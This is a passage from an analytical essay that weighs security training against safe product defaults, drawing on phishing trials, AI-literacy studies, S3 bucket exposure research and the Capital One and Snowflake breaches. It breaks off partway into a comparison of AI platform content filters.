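The UK government also reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Companies choose whether to get certified, and those that do were probably more careful to begin with, so this figure likely overstates the scheme's effect. Suppose uncertified companies make 100 claims per 1,000 policies and certified ones make 8. If the certified companies would have made only 40 anyway, the scheme prevented 32 claims, not 92. That is still an 80% reduction, but the 40 is a guess, and the real effect could be much smaller.

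A requirement reduces this problem because careless companies have to comply too. St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required its more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. This is better evidence about the effect of an outside check, but it comes from one company with no comparison group, so incidents might have fallen anyway. Firms that were already thinking about security may also have made other improvements at the same time.

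### Insurers and MFA

Insurers care whether a protection works because they pay when it doesn't. Many began to require multi-factor authentication (MFA) for cyber insurance around 2021, after losses from ransomware. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, later compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. In its 2023 report, *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, companies that used MFA for all their important data and remote access were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, while using it in only some places didn't help much.

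Marsh's comparison has the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials claims figure, since companies that apply MFA everywhere are probably better run in other ways. Like Microsoft's 80% figure, it is mainly evidence about MFA itself. Insurers' demands presumably persuaded some companies to adopt MFA, but these figures don't show how many.

A requirement also does little if nobody checks whether it has been met. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used MFA for administrators' access, but Travelers discovered only after the attack that MFA protected just the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer that asks a shop whether its chatbot has "appropriate access controls" could easily make the same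 mistake if it doesn't check the answer.

### Are there enough competent assessors?

The UK has one of the most developed markets for AI assurance, which means testing and evaluating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), counts 524 companies in this market. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But only a small part of the market is independent assessors, and it also includes companies that check their own AI.

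Assessors struggle to hire people who understand machine learning as well as law, ethics, data governance and technical standards. They also lack supervision. In 2025 the UK's national accreditation body had not accredited any existing AI assurance certifications, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A deployer therefore has much the same problem judging an assessor as it does judging a vendor.

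The government has responded with an £11 million fund for new assessment methods and a consortium, launched in June 2026 under BCS, the British professional body for computing. In its first year, the consortium is meant to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry group, so the companies that build AI will help to shape the profession that checks them. Their involvement is more useful for technical accuracy than for independence.

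### Objections to outside standards

Independent bodies sell training too. ISACA and the IAPP charge for exams and preparatory courses. BSI, Britain's standards body, publishes standards, runs courses on them and certifies companies against them. All three benefit when more people think they need a certificate. But none of them earns more when a deployer buys extra Claude or Copilot subscriptions, so they have less reason than the vendor to play down a product's weaknesses. Accreditation rules also forbid a certification body from designing a management system it will audit.

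Standards also take years to write, while vendors change their products every few months. The European Union cites late technical standards as one reason for postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems. An outside syllabus on Claude's settings would probably be out of date before a committee approved it. Advocates of independent standards can reply that the most useful rules change slowly. Least privilege, the rule that users and programs should have only the access they need, was good advice before chatbots existed and applies to any model. A standards body could set that rule and leave each vendor to teach which of its settings apply it.

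A stronger objection is that a standard will produce paperwork instead of safety. Interface opposes certifying AI literacy for now because nobody has a validated way to measure it at work. The best existing tests are for students and the general public, and an early certificate could become a "box-ticking exercise" that encourages untested courses. This is a good argument against another certificate for people, but it has less force against tests of running systems, because a tester can check whether a chatbot reveals a stranger's address without defining literacy.

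Finally, assessors depend on the companies they assess for information about AI systems. The UK roadmap recognises this, and the consortium will consider technical ways to give auditors access or guidelines on sharing information, according to Wiggin (2025), another law firm. Vendors are unlikely to show every assessor how they trained a model, and few assessors could make sense of it if they did. This matters less for the shop, because it controls its own database and can let an assessor inspect the permissions and attack the chatbot with little help from the vendor. It would still need the vendor to say when a new version of the model had made the results out of date.

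## Whether training changes what people do at work

Vendors' courses and the outside syllabuses that critics would prefer are both based on the assumption that people who learn about a risk will act differently at work. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers train staff against phishing, and researchers can measure the result by sending fake phishing emails and counting the clicks. This evidence comes from computer security rather than AI, and much of it is discouraging.

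### The UC San Diego Health trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a healthcare organisation in California. In 2023 the organisation sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all.

UC San Diego Health randomly divided its employees into five groups of nearly 4,000 each. When people in the control group clicked on the link in a test phishing email, they saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. Everyone else who clicked saw a page that told them they had failed a test and taught them how to spot phishing emails. One group got a standard page of tips, and another got a standard exercise with questions. The last two groups got versions of the page and the exercise rewritten around the email they had just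 fallen for.

People in the four trained groups were 9.5% less likely than the control group to click on later emails, an absolute difference of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, as these five examples show.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group that clicked | Trained groups that clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
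| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An attacker can choose to send the vacation email. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier emails.

Employees also had to take a general security course every year. If its lessons helped and then faded, people who had just taken the course should have clicked less than people who took it ten months earlier. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference, even for staff who were overdue to repeat it. This result is weaker than the one for the training pages because everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. A course whose benefits never faded would produce the same pattern. Such lasting benefits seem unlikely, though, because earlier studies found that gains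 in security quiz scores disappeared within about five months, long before an Anthropic or AWS certificate expires.

### Few people finished the training

People completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People don't seem to have grown tired of repeated training, because they finished their first session no more often than later ones.

People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later phishing test than people who received an exercise but did not finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely both to finish an exercise and to avoid phishing. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. If carefulness explained the difference, people who finished a page of tips should also have done better than those who closed it, but they did not.

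This argument isn't conclusive, because the people who finished the exercise may already have been more careful than those who finished the page of tips. Finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing the tips only meant clicking a button at the bottom. The trial can't rule this out because it assigned the type of training at random but let people choose whether to finish.

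### A company where training backfired

An earlier trial found that training did some harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company in logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, the company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. It chose half the employees at random to see a training page if they fell for one.

The half with training clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often. Reading the training page was voluntary, and the trial doesn't show that every kind of training would have this effect. But a specialist company designed the page following recommended practice, so it wasn't an unusually bad example.

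One possible reason is that the page gave people a false sense of security. In later interviews at a partner company, some employees said they had mistaken the fake emails for real attacks and thought the training page meant the IT department had stopped them. An employee who believes this has less reason to be careful next time.

The same trial tested a change to the email software that showed some employees a short warning above each fake email, saying it looked suspicious. These employees clicked 1,427 times, while an equally large group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, so the warning cut clicks by 64%. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion didn't do significantly better.

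This comparison supports relying on safe defaults rather than training. When one company tested both with the same fake emails, an automatic warning prevented most of the clicks, while the training page seems to have added some. The trial probably overstates how well warnings would work in practice, because the company attached them to every fake email that employees in the warning group received. A real filter would miss some phishing emails and flag some harmless ones.

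### Reminders without lessons

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of phishing training helps. They studied 4,554 employees of a Swiss company, who each received three fake emails over about six weeks. Some of those who entered their details on a fake website then saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group got neither.

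Among people who fell for at least one email, about 32% of the control group fell for another, compared with 22% of those who had seen the training page and 15% of those who had only received the warning email. The difference between the last two groups wasn't statistically significant, although people who got the warning clicked on fewer links. The warning contained no lesson about phishing, so Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly by reminding people of the threat.

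The groups were small. The clearest difference was that about ten people in the control group fell for all three emails, compared with one in the group shown the training page. The study also lasted only six weeks, and the effect of a reminder may wear off soon afterwards.

Still, the San Diego figures fit this explanation. People there finished about a fifth of the interactive exercises. If finishing an exercise cut later clicks by 19% and nothing else helped, the overall reduction would be about 4%. The trained groups clicked 9.5% less than the control group, so much of the benefit probably came from being told they had failed a test.

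In the Swiss study, the obvious ways to make people take training more seriously didn't help much. Compulsory training made no significant difference to employees who had failed twice, and neither did a promised box of chocolates for reporting phishing. Even the people who fell for the most emails said they learned little that was new or useful from the training material, so their problem seems to have been inattention rather than a lack of knowledge.

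### More training and fewer incidents in Korea

However, *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents* (Kweon, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that among 7,089 Korean organisations, those that gave more security training had fewer incidents.

Incidents matter more than clicks on fake emails, and security training covers much more than phishing, so this result doesn't directly contradict the trials. But as with Cyber Essentials, the organisations chose how much to do, and those that train more probably also have better software and more security staff. Some organisations could also order extra training after an attack, which would bias the result in the other direction. The study is a reason not to dismiss security training altogether, but it's much weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial.

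### Are engineers like people reading email?

A phishing email tests people's attention for a few seconds while they're busy with something else. A developer who connects a chatbot to a shop's order database has more time to think, and can look things up or ask a colleague to check the work. The developer may also not know something important, such as that Bedrock's input check has to be switched on. A course can correct ignorance more easily than distraction, so there is a reasonable case that training would help developers more than it helps people reading email.

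Engineers preparing for a supervised exam will also spend more than ten seconds on the material, which removes one cause of the poor results in San Diego. They can still forget what they learned or ignore it when a launch is due.

The phishing trials are probably a better guide to how training would affect the hospital clerk who checks letters drafted by an AI assistant. Most of the letters will be fine, and the clerk has to notice the rare bad one during a busy day. Even a clerk who knows that AI makes mistakes may miss it.

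### Official documentation and web forums

One experiment with programmers comes closer to the work of building an AI system, although it concerned phone apps. It tested whether official documentation leads developers to write safer code than a web forum does. The results first appeared in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), and Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) described them in more detail.

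In one study, 54 Android developers, most of them students, attempted four programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One task was to store a user's password, and another was to make a button dial a support number. Every task had at least one secure solution and one insecure solution that also worked. The instructions didn't mention security. Some participants could use only Google's official Android documentation, some only the programming forum Stack Overflow, and some only two books. The rest could use whatever they liked.

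| What participants could use | Working and secure solutions | Working but insecure solutions | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Two books | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Anything | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Stack Overflow | 18 | 17 | 51% |

The official documentation and Stack Overflow groups produced the same number of secure solutions. The documentation group does better in the last column because it wrote far less insecure code, but it got only 40% of the tasks working, against 67% for the Stack Overflow group.

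At work, a developer can't leave the task unsolved and will look for help elsewhere. The participants who were free to use any resource also looked for help. They spent time reading the official documentation, then often copied code from Stack Overflow as the deadline approached. Only 17% of the forum threads that participants visited contained secure code. Insecure forum code also ends up in real products. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) found security-related code from the forum in 15.4% of 1.3 million Android apps, and nearly all of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

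This result partly supports people who trust vendors to teach. The vendor's advice was the safest available, but it was too hard to use under time pressure. Ready-made code with safe settings, like Google Cloud's blueprints, might work better than another page of explanation. Developers today may ask an AI assistant instead of using a forum, and this experiment can't show whether that makes their code safer.

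Experience didn't make much difference to security. The 14 professionals got more tasks working than the other participants, but about the same share of their working solutions was secure (69%, against 66% for the others). Participants also tended to overlook security when setting permissions. In the phone-button task, the insecure solution asked for a permission the app didn't need, yet only 22% of participants said they had considered security. Deciding what a chatbot may read is a similar choice, so a useful course would teach developers to recognise it as a security decision and to choose the right setting.

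### Trials of AI training

Several recent trials test whether training helps people rely on AI less blindly. The most encouraging is *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a study of 116 pupils at a French middle school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how AI models work and fail, which included practice in improving prompts and judging answers. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of these prompts left out important information.

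Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. When they used one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers were also slightly better. This is a large change for a two-hour workshop, but the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The study doesn't show whether the habit lasted longer than two days.

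A shorter lesson in Estonia had worse results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction or a text about how ChatGPT works and what its limits are. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them.

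The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad. Students who read it accepted 48.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct advice, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they made the wrong choice about 43% of the time, compared with about 38% for the control group.

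Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found something similar in a study where people classified images with advice from an unreliable AI. Urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the German research group behind the study.

The French workshop may have worked better because it was longer and gave pupils practice. Practice might also explain why the interactive exercises in San Diego seemed to work better than the pages of tips. But this is only a guess, because the French and Estonian studies differ in many ways, including their size and tasks. Both also tested school pupils, who have less at stake than people at work.

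Even much longer training leaves professionals vulnerable to bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the six patients.

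Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But a hospital can't assume that staff will catch an AI's mistakes just because they have taken a course, even one far longer than most on OpenAI Academy.

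Other trials of AI training mostly test whether it helps people use AI more or get more out of it. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, tested whether training helped 164 law students use AI productively in an exam. Alfaro et al. (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, plan to measure whether reminders and training get reluctant employees to adopt it. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* covers more than 700 managers at about 300 branches of a large bank in Mexico and Spain. The trial is due to run until June 2027 and will measure how well the managers do their jobs.

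None of these AI trials measures whether a deployed system becomes safer. A bank manager might write better emails to clients after a course and still paste confidential data into the wrong tool. We have to infer the effect on deployed systems from phishing and programming experiments and from classroom tests, which are a poor substitute for checking what trained developers build.

### An illustrative calculation

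A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why training can have a small overall effect even if it works well for some people. Suppose 1,000 developers would each make ten security errors in a year, or 10,000 in total. Their employers assign a course to 60% of them, half of those people complete it, and 40% of those who complete it apply what they learned. That leaves 120 developers. If each makes 20% fewer errors, they avoid 240 errors between them, which is 2.4% of the total:

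0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.024

Now suppose the vendor changes a default setting instead, 90% of the developers keep it, and it also cuts their errors by 20%. The total falls by 18%:

0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

*Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026) reports from a US survey in November 2025 that many employers still weren't providing access to AI tools or training in them. The 60% figure for the share of people assigned a course could therefore be too high for many companies.

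Completion depends heavily on whether the employer requires the training. In San Diego, people completed only 24% of the optional training sessions, but about 84% of staff were up to date with the compulsory annual course. A certification requirement could raise completion to close to 100%. If every developer finished the course and 40% still applied it, errors would fall by 8%, less than half as much as with the default.

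The share of people who apply their training at work is the hardest number to estimate. The French pupils changed their behaviour after two days, but they were in a classroom and knew they were doing exercises. The Android developers who could use any source had the official documentation open but often copied from the forum. Neither study followed people back to work after a course.

The 19% improvement from San Diego's interactive exercises is close to the invented 20%, though some or all of it may reflect who chose to finish. The Estonian students showed no clear improvement, and employees in the first study by Lain and colleagues got worse. Microsoft's experience with login settings suggests it is plausible that 90% of customers would keep a default protection. The assumption that both methods cut errors by 20% keeps the comparison simple, but some defaults will cut them by far more and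 others by almost nothing.

The calculation also treats all developers as equally important, which they aren't. If one of the 120 who apply the course manages a company's security settings, that person can switch on a protection for thousands of colleagues. Training such an administrator can have much the same effect as a vendor's default. This is a good reason to train the people who control settings and permissions before buying a short course for everybody.

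Defaults can't prevent some mistakes, such as misjudging which of the shop's records are confidential. Even a 2.4% reduction in such mistakes would be better than nothing, and a course that gives practice to the few people who make these decisions might well achieve a larger reduction.

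## What cloud misconfiguration breaches show about the causes of error

A course can prevent a mistake only if people make it because they don't know better. If the product is confusing, or people are in a hurry and nothing stops them, changing the product will probably help more. Cloud storage is a good case for studying these causes, because customers have been exposing private files on Amazon's S3 service for well over a decade and researchers have measured the problem several times. This evidence is about cloud computing rather than AI, although the shop's chatbot might well keep its order records in S3.

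### How a private bucket becomes public

S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. *Heads-Up*, an AWS blog post about changes to the service, points out that buckets have always been private by default. Only the owner's account can access a new bucket, so someone has to change a setting before strangers can read its files.

Customers often have a good reason to do this, such as showing pictures on a website. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes the two main ways they can do it. An access control list (ACL) belongs to one bucket or one file and records who may use it. A bucket policy is a single document that can cover many files and set conditions. To work out who can open a file, a developer may have to check the file's ACL, the bucket's ACL and the bucket's policy.

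Suppose the shop keeps its product photos and a weekly export of its orders in the same bucket. A developer who wants the photos to appear on the website writes a policy that makes every file in the bucket public. The photos appear as intended. The policy also exposes the orders, but this doesn't break anything on the website, so the developer has no reason to look again.

Setting names can also mislead people. S3 lets customers share files with a group called "authenticated users", which sounds like the customer's own staff but means anyone with an AWS account.

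A storage bucket marked private may still be open to outsiders. In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) could read the permissions of 11,753 private AWS buckets, and 636 of them (5%) let anyone change those permissions, so a stranger could have made the bucket public. They found no such buckets on Google's or Alibaba's cloud, and they blame the complexity of AWS's system, which had over 100 separate permissions, compared with 14 on Google's and a choice of three settings on Alibaba's.

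Having fewer permission options doesn't stop people from choosing the wrong one, though. Of the 123 public Alibaba buckets whose permissions the team could read, 70 let strangers add or delete files. The sample is small, but it suggests that complexity explains hidden exposure better than it explains carelessness.

### Counting open buckets

Nobody outside the cloud companies has a full list of buckets, so researchers have to find them by guessing names or collecting names from web pages and internet traffic records. Between February and June 2018, Continella and colleagues tried nearly 8.8 million possible names and found 240,461 real buckets. Anyone could list the files in 14.2% of them, read at least some files in 11.4%, and add files to 2.7%. The team did not download files to check whether they were readable.

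Many of the buckets were meant to be public, so these percentages don't measure how often people made mistakes. A public file that nobody would want to share is a better sign of a mistake. Continella and colleagues found copies of databases in 249 of the 27,492 readable buckets (just under 1%), and files that probably held secret keys in fewer.

Cable and colleagues thought such scans missed the worst cases because they mostly found buckets with very short names. Vulnerable buckets were twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names. The team therefore trained software on the names of real buckets so that it could guess others. Using this and other sources, they collected 2.1 million buckets on three clouds between 2019 and 2021. About 173,000 (8%) were public, and 10.6% of those contained files with sensitive-looking names, such as backups and private keys.

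They also found that the problem on AWS was getting worse. Public buckets that customers had created or updated in the past year were four times as likely to have dangerous permissions as those last updated ten years earlier. This may be partly because owners had had longer to fix or delete the older buckets. The cloud had also become easier to use, so more beginners were using it.

Attackers look for these buckets too. For *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues set up 232 decoy buckets on AWS during 2022, many named after well-known companies. Somebody found the first within 40 minutes. In the second part of the experiment, the decoys contained login details for a server that the researchers controlled. Eight intruders tried to use them, more than 3,000 times in total.

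Stealing files took longer than finding the buckets. In the first part of the experiment, 27 days passed before anyone successfully downloaded a file. A weekly automated check would have found the open buckets before then, while an annual audit or refresher course would probably have come too late. Real companies can't count on having that long.

AWS was slower than the intruders. It sent warnings about only four of the 232 decoys, and it sent those in the second part of the experiment because people had reported the buckets. Cable and colleagues had waited four months for a warning about their own decoys.

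### What happened when researchers told the owners

Teaching helps owners who don't know how to secure a bucket, but those who haven't noticed that theirs is open need an alert. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) provide the best evidence on this in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*. Using an index from January 2024, they searched about 9 million files from open buckets for passwords and digital keys that still worked, and found 215. One set, from a government body, gave access to another 230 buckets.

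The researchers identified the owners in 160 cases and emailed them through a respected volunteer security group. Owners at least partly fixed 95 of the leaks, 54 of them within about a day. The people who reacted quickly evidently knew what to do and had the authority to do it. They hadn't known the file was public, and they could not have learned that from a general course on cloud security.

Other owners may have needed the course. In 25 cases, they blocked access to the file but left the leaked key working, so anyone who had already copied it could keep using it. Owners closed the bucket, closed the file and cancelled the key for only 19 leaks. A short lesson could teach people to cancel the key, but El Yadmani and colleagues suggest that some owners left it active because several working systems depended on it and would have stopped without it.

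Owners took no action on the remaining 65 leaks. Some may never have seen the email, others may have abandoned the bucket, and some buckets may have been decoys.

The government body shows why knowledge isn't always enough. It blocked access to its file the day after the warning, but the file was public again within a week. The researchers think an automated system probably republished it with the wrong permissions. The staff knew about the problem and had already fixed it once, so the remaining fault was in their software.

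The researchers couldn't identify the owner for 50 leaks, so they reported those leaks to the cloud companies instead. Only Amazon replied, saying that customers were responsible for fixing such problems. That follows the shared responsibility model, but Amazon, unlike the researchers, knew who its customers were.

### From warnings to a new default

AWS did more about public buckets in general than this reply suggests. For years it had relied mainly on the private default and documentation, but a series of embarrassing leaks in 2017 led it to act. iTnews' *AWS warns users about open S3 buckets* lists two of them, the records of 6 million Verizon customers and a collection of top secret files managed by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. That July, AWS emailed customers a list of their public buckets and urged them to check each one, according to AWSInsider (2017).

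In November 2017 AWS added a warning label for public buckets to its console, the web page where customers manage their buckets. *New Amazon S3 Encryption & Security Features* explains that the console would also show whether a list or a policy had made a bucket public. This was a sensible answer to the confusion between the two systems.

The leaks continued into 2018. That August, a researcher found an open bucket belonging to Spyfone, which sold software for monitoring children's phones. The bucket held several terabytes of photos and other intimate data (Fortune, 2018). TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concludes that none of the 2017 measures seemed to work.

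That may be slightly too harsh. Cable and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018, around the time AWS launched a tool for finding sensitive data and published several articles on S3 security. Within a year the share was rising again. The dip could have had other causes, but I would expect warnings to bring only a short-lived improvement, because they reach the people using a product at the time and not those who start a year later.

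In late 2018 AWS introduced a stronger protection, described in its *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*. An administrator could block public access for a whole account, and nobody could override this for a single bucket. AWS also turned the block on by default for new buckets that customers created in the console. But many companies create their buckets with code, and those buckets still started without it. In April 2023 AWS began turning on the block and disabling ACLs for all new buckets.

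| When | What AWS did | What it left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2017 | Made new buckets private and documented the settings | Understanding how several kinds of permission combine |
| July 2017 | Emailed the owners of public buckets | Reading the email and checking each bucket |
| November 2017 | Labelled public buckets in the console | Looking at the console |
| Late 2018 | Offered an account-wide block, and switched the block on for new buckets made in the console | Switching it on for older buckets and those made with code |
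| April 2023 | Switched the block on for all new buckets | Checking older buckets |

In S3's early years, a great many buckets leaked even though they had been private by default from the beginning, which complicates the case for safe defaults. A private default offers little protection if one careless change can undo it. Under the 2023 settings, the shop's developer would get an error message when trying to open the whole bucket and would have to remove the block in a separate step. A developer can still open the bucket deliberately, but it's hard to do by accident.

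The change didn't affect existing buckets, for which AWS's *Securing your Amazon S3 buckets* recommends a five-phase programme of scanning, repairs and monitoring. The guide includes sample code, which AWS warns isn't ready for real use, and relies partly on services that cost extra. It is the kind of hardening guide that CISA criticises, and a company without a security engineer is unlikely to complete it. The guide's most useful advice for a small company is simply to turn on the account-wide block if no bucket needs to be public. The block covers old buckets as well as new ones.

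### Did the 2023 default reduce exposure?

None of these studies isolates the effect of the new default. Continella and colleagues, Cable and colleagues and the honeybucket team all collected their data before the change. El Yadmani and colleagues give later counts from GrayhatWarfare, a search engine for open buckets, but those counts start three months after the change.

| Cloud provider | Open buckets, July 2023 | Open buckets, January 2024 | Change |
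|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 375,451 | 316,180 | −16% |
| Google Cloud | 163,424 | 74,132 | −55% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100,702 | 55,846 | −45% |
| DigitalOcean | 8,096 | 7,138 | −12% |

The fall at AWS may not be due to the new default. The counts for Google and Microsoft fell much further, and AWS's change didn't apply to them. The search engine also removes buckets when owners ask, and its coverage has varied over the years. El Yadmani and colleagues see no pattern in the counts.

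They call the new default "likely insufficient" because so many buckets with private information were still open. That is true of the problem as a whole, but the number of open buckets is a weak test of the default, which was never meant to close old ones. For each file type, at least half of the files they examined were last changed in 2023 or earlier.

AWS could answer the question. AWS (2023) reports that it introduced the change region by region between 5 and 28 April 2023, so for about three weeks some customers had the new default while others didn't. AWS could check how many buckets created in each group later became public. It could also compare buckets made with code, which got a new default, to buckets made in the console, which have had the block since 2018. Its announcements of the change include neither comparison. Microsoft did publish compromise rates for its login defaults,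 though the comparison was imperfect.

The case for the S3 default therefore depends more on how it works than on measured results. It blocks the most common route to accidental exposure. Continella and colleagues had called for stricter defaults and automatic checks five years earlier, even though they cited a study that attributed many permission errors to a lack of knowledge or experience.

### Capital One and the firewall's permissions

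Some breaches happen to customers who know the cloud well. Capital One, an American bank, had moved to AWS earlier than most of its competitors and had written its own software to enforce rules in the cloud. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, stole data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from the bank's storage.

The bank had misconfigured a firewall in front of a web application, which let outsiders send requests through the firewall to other systems. Thompson used it to contact an internal AWS service that gives each server temporary login credentials. The credentials belonged to the firewall, but they also gave access to hundreds of private storage buckets. The bank learned of the theft about four months later, when a stranger emailed it.

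An introductory course would probably have changed nothing, since the bank's engineers must have known about least privilege. A practical exercise in tracing what an attacker could do with each server's credentials might have helped more. The difficulty was seeing how two faults combined. The firewall error would have mattered much less if the firewall's credentials hadn't given access to the storage, and without that error the excessive permissions might have gone unnoticed for years.

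The later S3 default wouldn't have helped either, because Thompson had valid credentials. A safer default for the credentials service might have helped. In November 2019, after the breach, AWS released a version of the service that requires an extra step, which attackers usually can't complete through a misdirected firewall. At first AWS let customers decide whether to require the new version.

In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, fined Capital One $80 million. It found that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses in its cloud systems, and that the board hadn't acted effectively on some of the concerns they did raise. A better audit could have caught the fault by comparing the access the firewall needed with the access its credentials allowed, but somebody senior would still have had to insist on the repair.

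### Snowflake and the missing second login step

The 2024 thefts from Snowflake customers were much simpler. Snowflake runs a platform where companies store and analyse data. Thieves logged in to customers' accounts with passwords that malicious software had stolen from employees' and contractors' computers, in some cases years earlier. AT&T, Ticketmaster and Santander were among the victims. Snowflake and Mandiant, the security company that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that might have been affected. Mandiant found no evidence that the thieves had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

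The Snowflake accounts that the attackers entered didn't use multi-factor authentication (MFA). Snowflake offered MFA but didn't require it, and users had to enrol themselves. Many of the stolen passwords still worked because nobody had changed them since the theft.

Security staff at a large phone company presumably didn't need a course to learn that MFA is useful. Training might have persuaded some administrators to chase the users who hadn't enrolled, but it would have had to reach contractors too. Mandiant traced some of the stolen passwords to computers that contractors also used for games and pirated software.

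A default requiring MFA for everyone who logged in to Snowflake with a password would have changed far more, because a stolen password alone wouldn't have been enough. This fits Microsoft's experience with login defaults. The main exception is accounts that programs use to log in, which need a different protection.

An audit could also have caught the problem with little effort by listing every account without MFA and every password that was several years old. It would have had to check the accounts directly, because a questionnaire can miss such a gap, as the insurer Travelers discovered.

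Snowflake changed its product after the thefts. In July 2024 it gave administrators a way to require MFA for all users, and that autumn it made MFA the default for people in new accounts. It later announced that it would phase out password-only logins.

### Is it nearly always the customer's fault?

People who sell cloud services or security advice often say that 99% of cloud security failures are the customer's fault. The number comes from a 2019 forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, that covered the years through 2025. Gartner had earlier predicted 95% through 2020. Neither number is a count of breaches, but people often quote both as findings.

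The claim also depends on what counts as fault. Under the shared responsibility model, almost every public bucket is the customer's fault by definition, and so are the Snowflake thefts. If a vendor made its settings more confusing, customers would make more mistakes and their share of the blame would rise. A high percentage is therefore poor evidence that customers need more training. AWS has acknowledged that S3's flexibility could lead a user to make a bucket insecure by accident.

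Some serious failures are clearly the provider's fault. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about two dozen organisations, including US government departments. Those customers could not have kept the hackers out by changing their settings. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and blamed a series of errors by the company.

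Recent breach data don't support a single figure for the customer's share. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which covers far more than the cloud, found that attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 22% of cases, through software vulnerabilities in 20% and by phishing in 16%. In the cloud attacks Google Cloud studied in the first half of 2025, weak or missing credentials were the way in for about 47% and misconfiguration for about 29%. In the second half, flaws in third-party software were the most common way in, at about 45%. Because the leading cause can change within six months, a course built around last year's breaches may prepare people for the wrong attack.

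These statistics record how attackers got in but not why the customer left the system exposed. A public bucket counts as a misconfiguration whether the developer had never heard of bucket policies, misread one, or meant to restrict access later. Investigators could tell these cases apart only by asking the developer, and breach reports rarely include the answer.

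## Safety settings on AI platforms and what deployers do with them

AI vendors haven't agreed on which settings are safer for their products, whereas security specialists generally agree that a private storage bucket is safer than a public one and that two login checks are safer than one. By default, Microsoft provides a working content filter and Google provides a minimal one, while developers using Amazon Bedrock have to set one up themselves.

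### Content filters on three platforms

A content filter checks the text going into a model or coming out of it and blocks harmful material. Vendors also train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a model without a filter still has some protection.

| Platform, late 2026 | If the developer sets nothing | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
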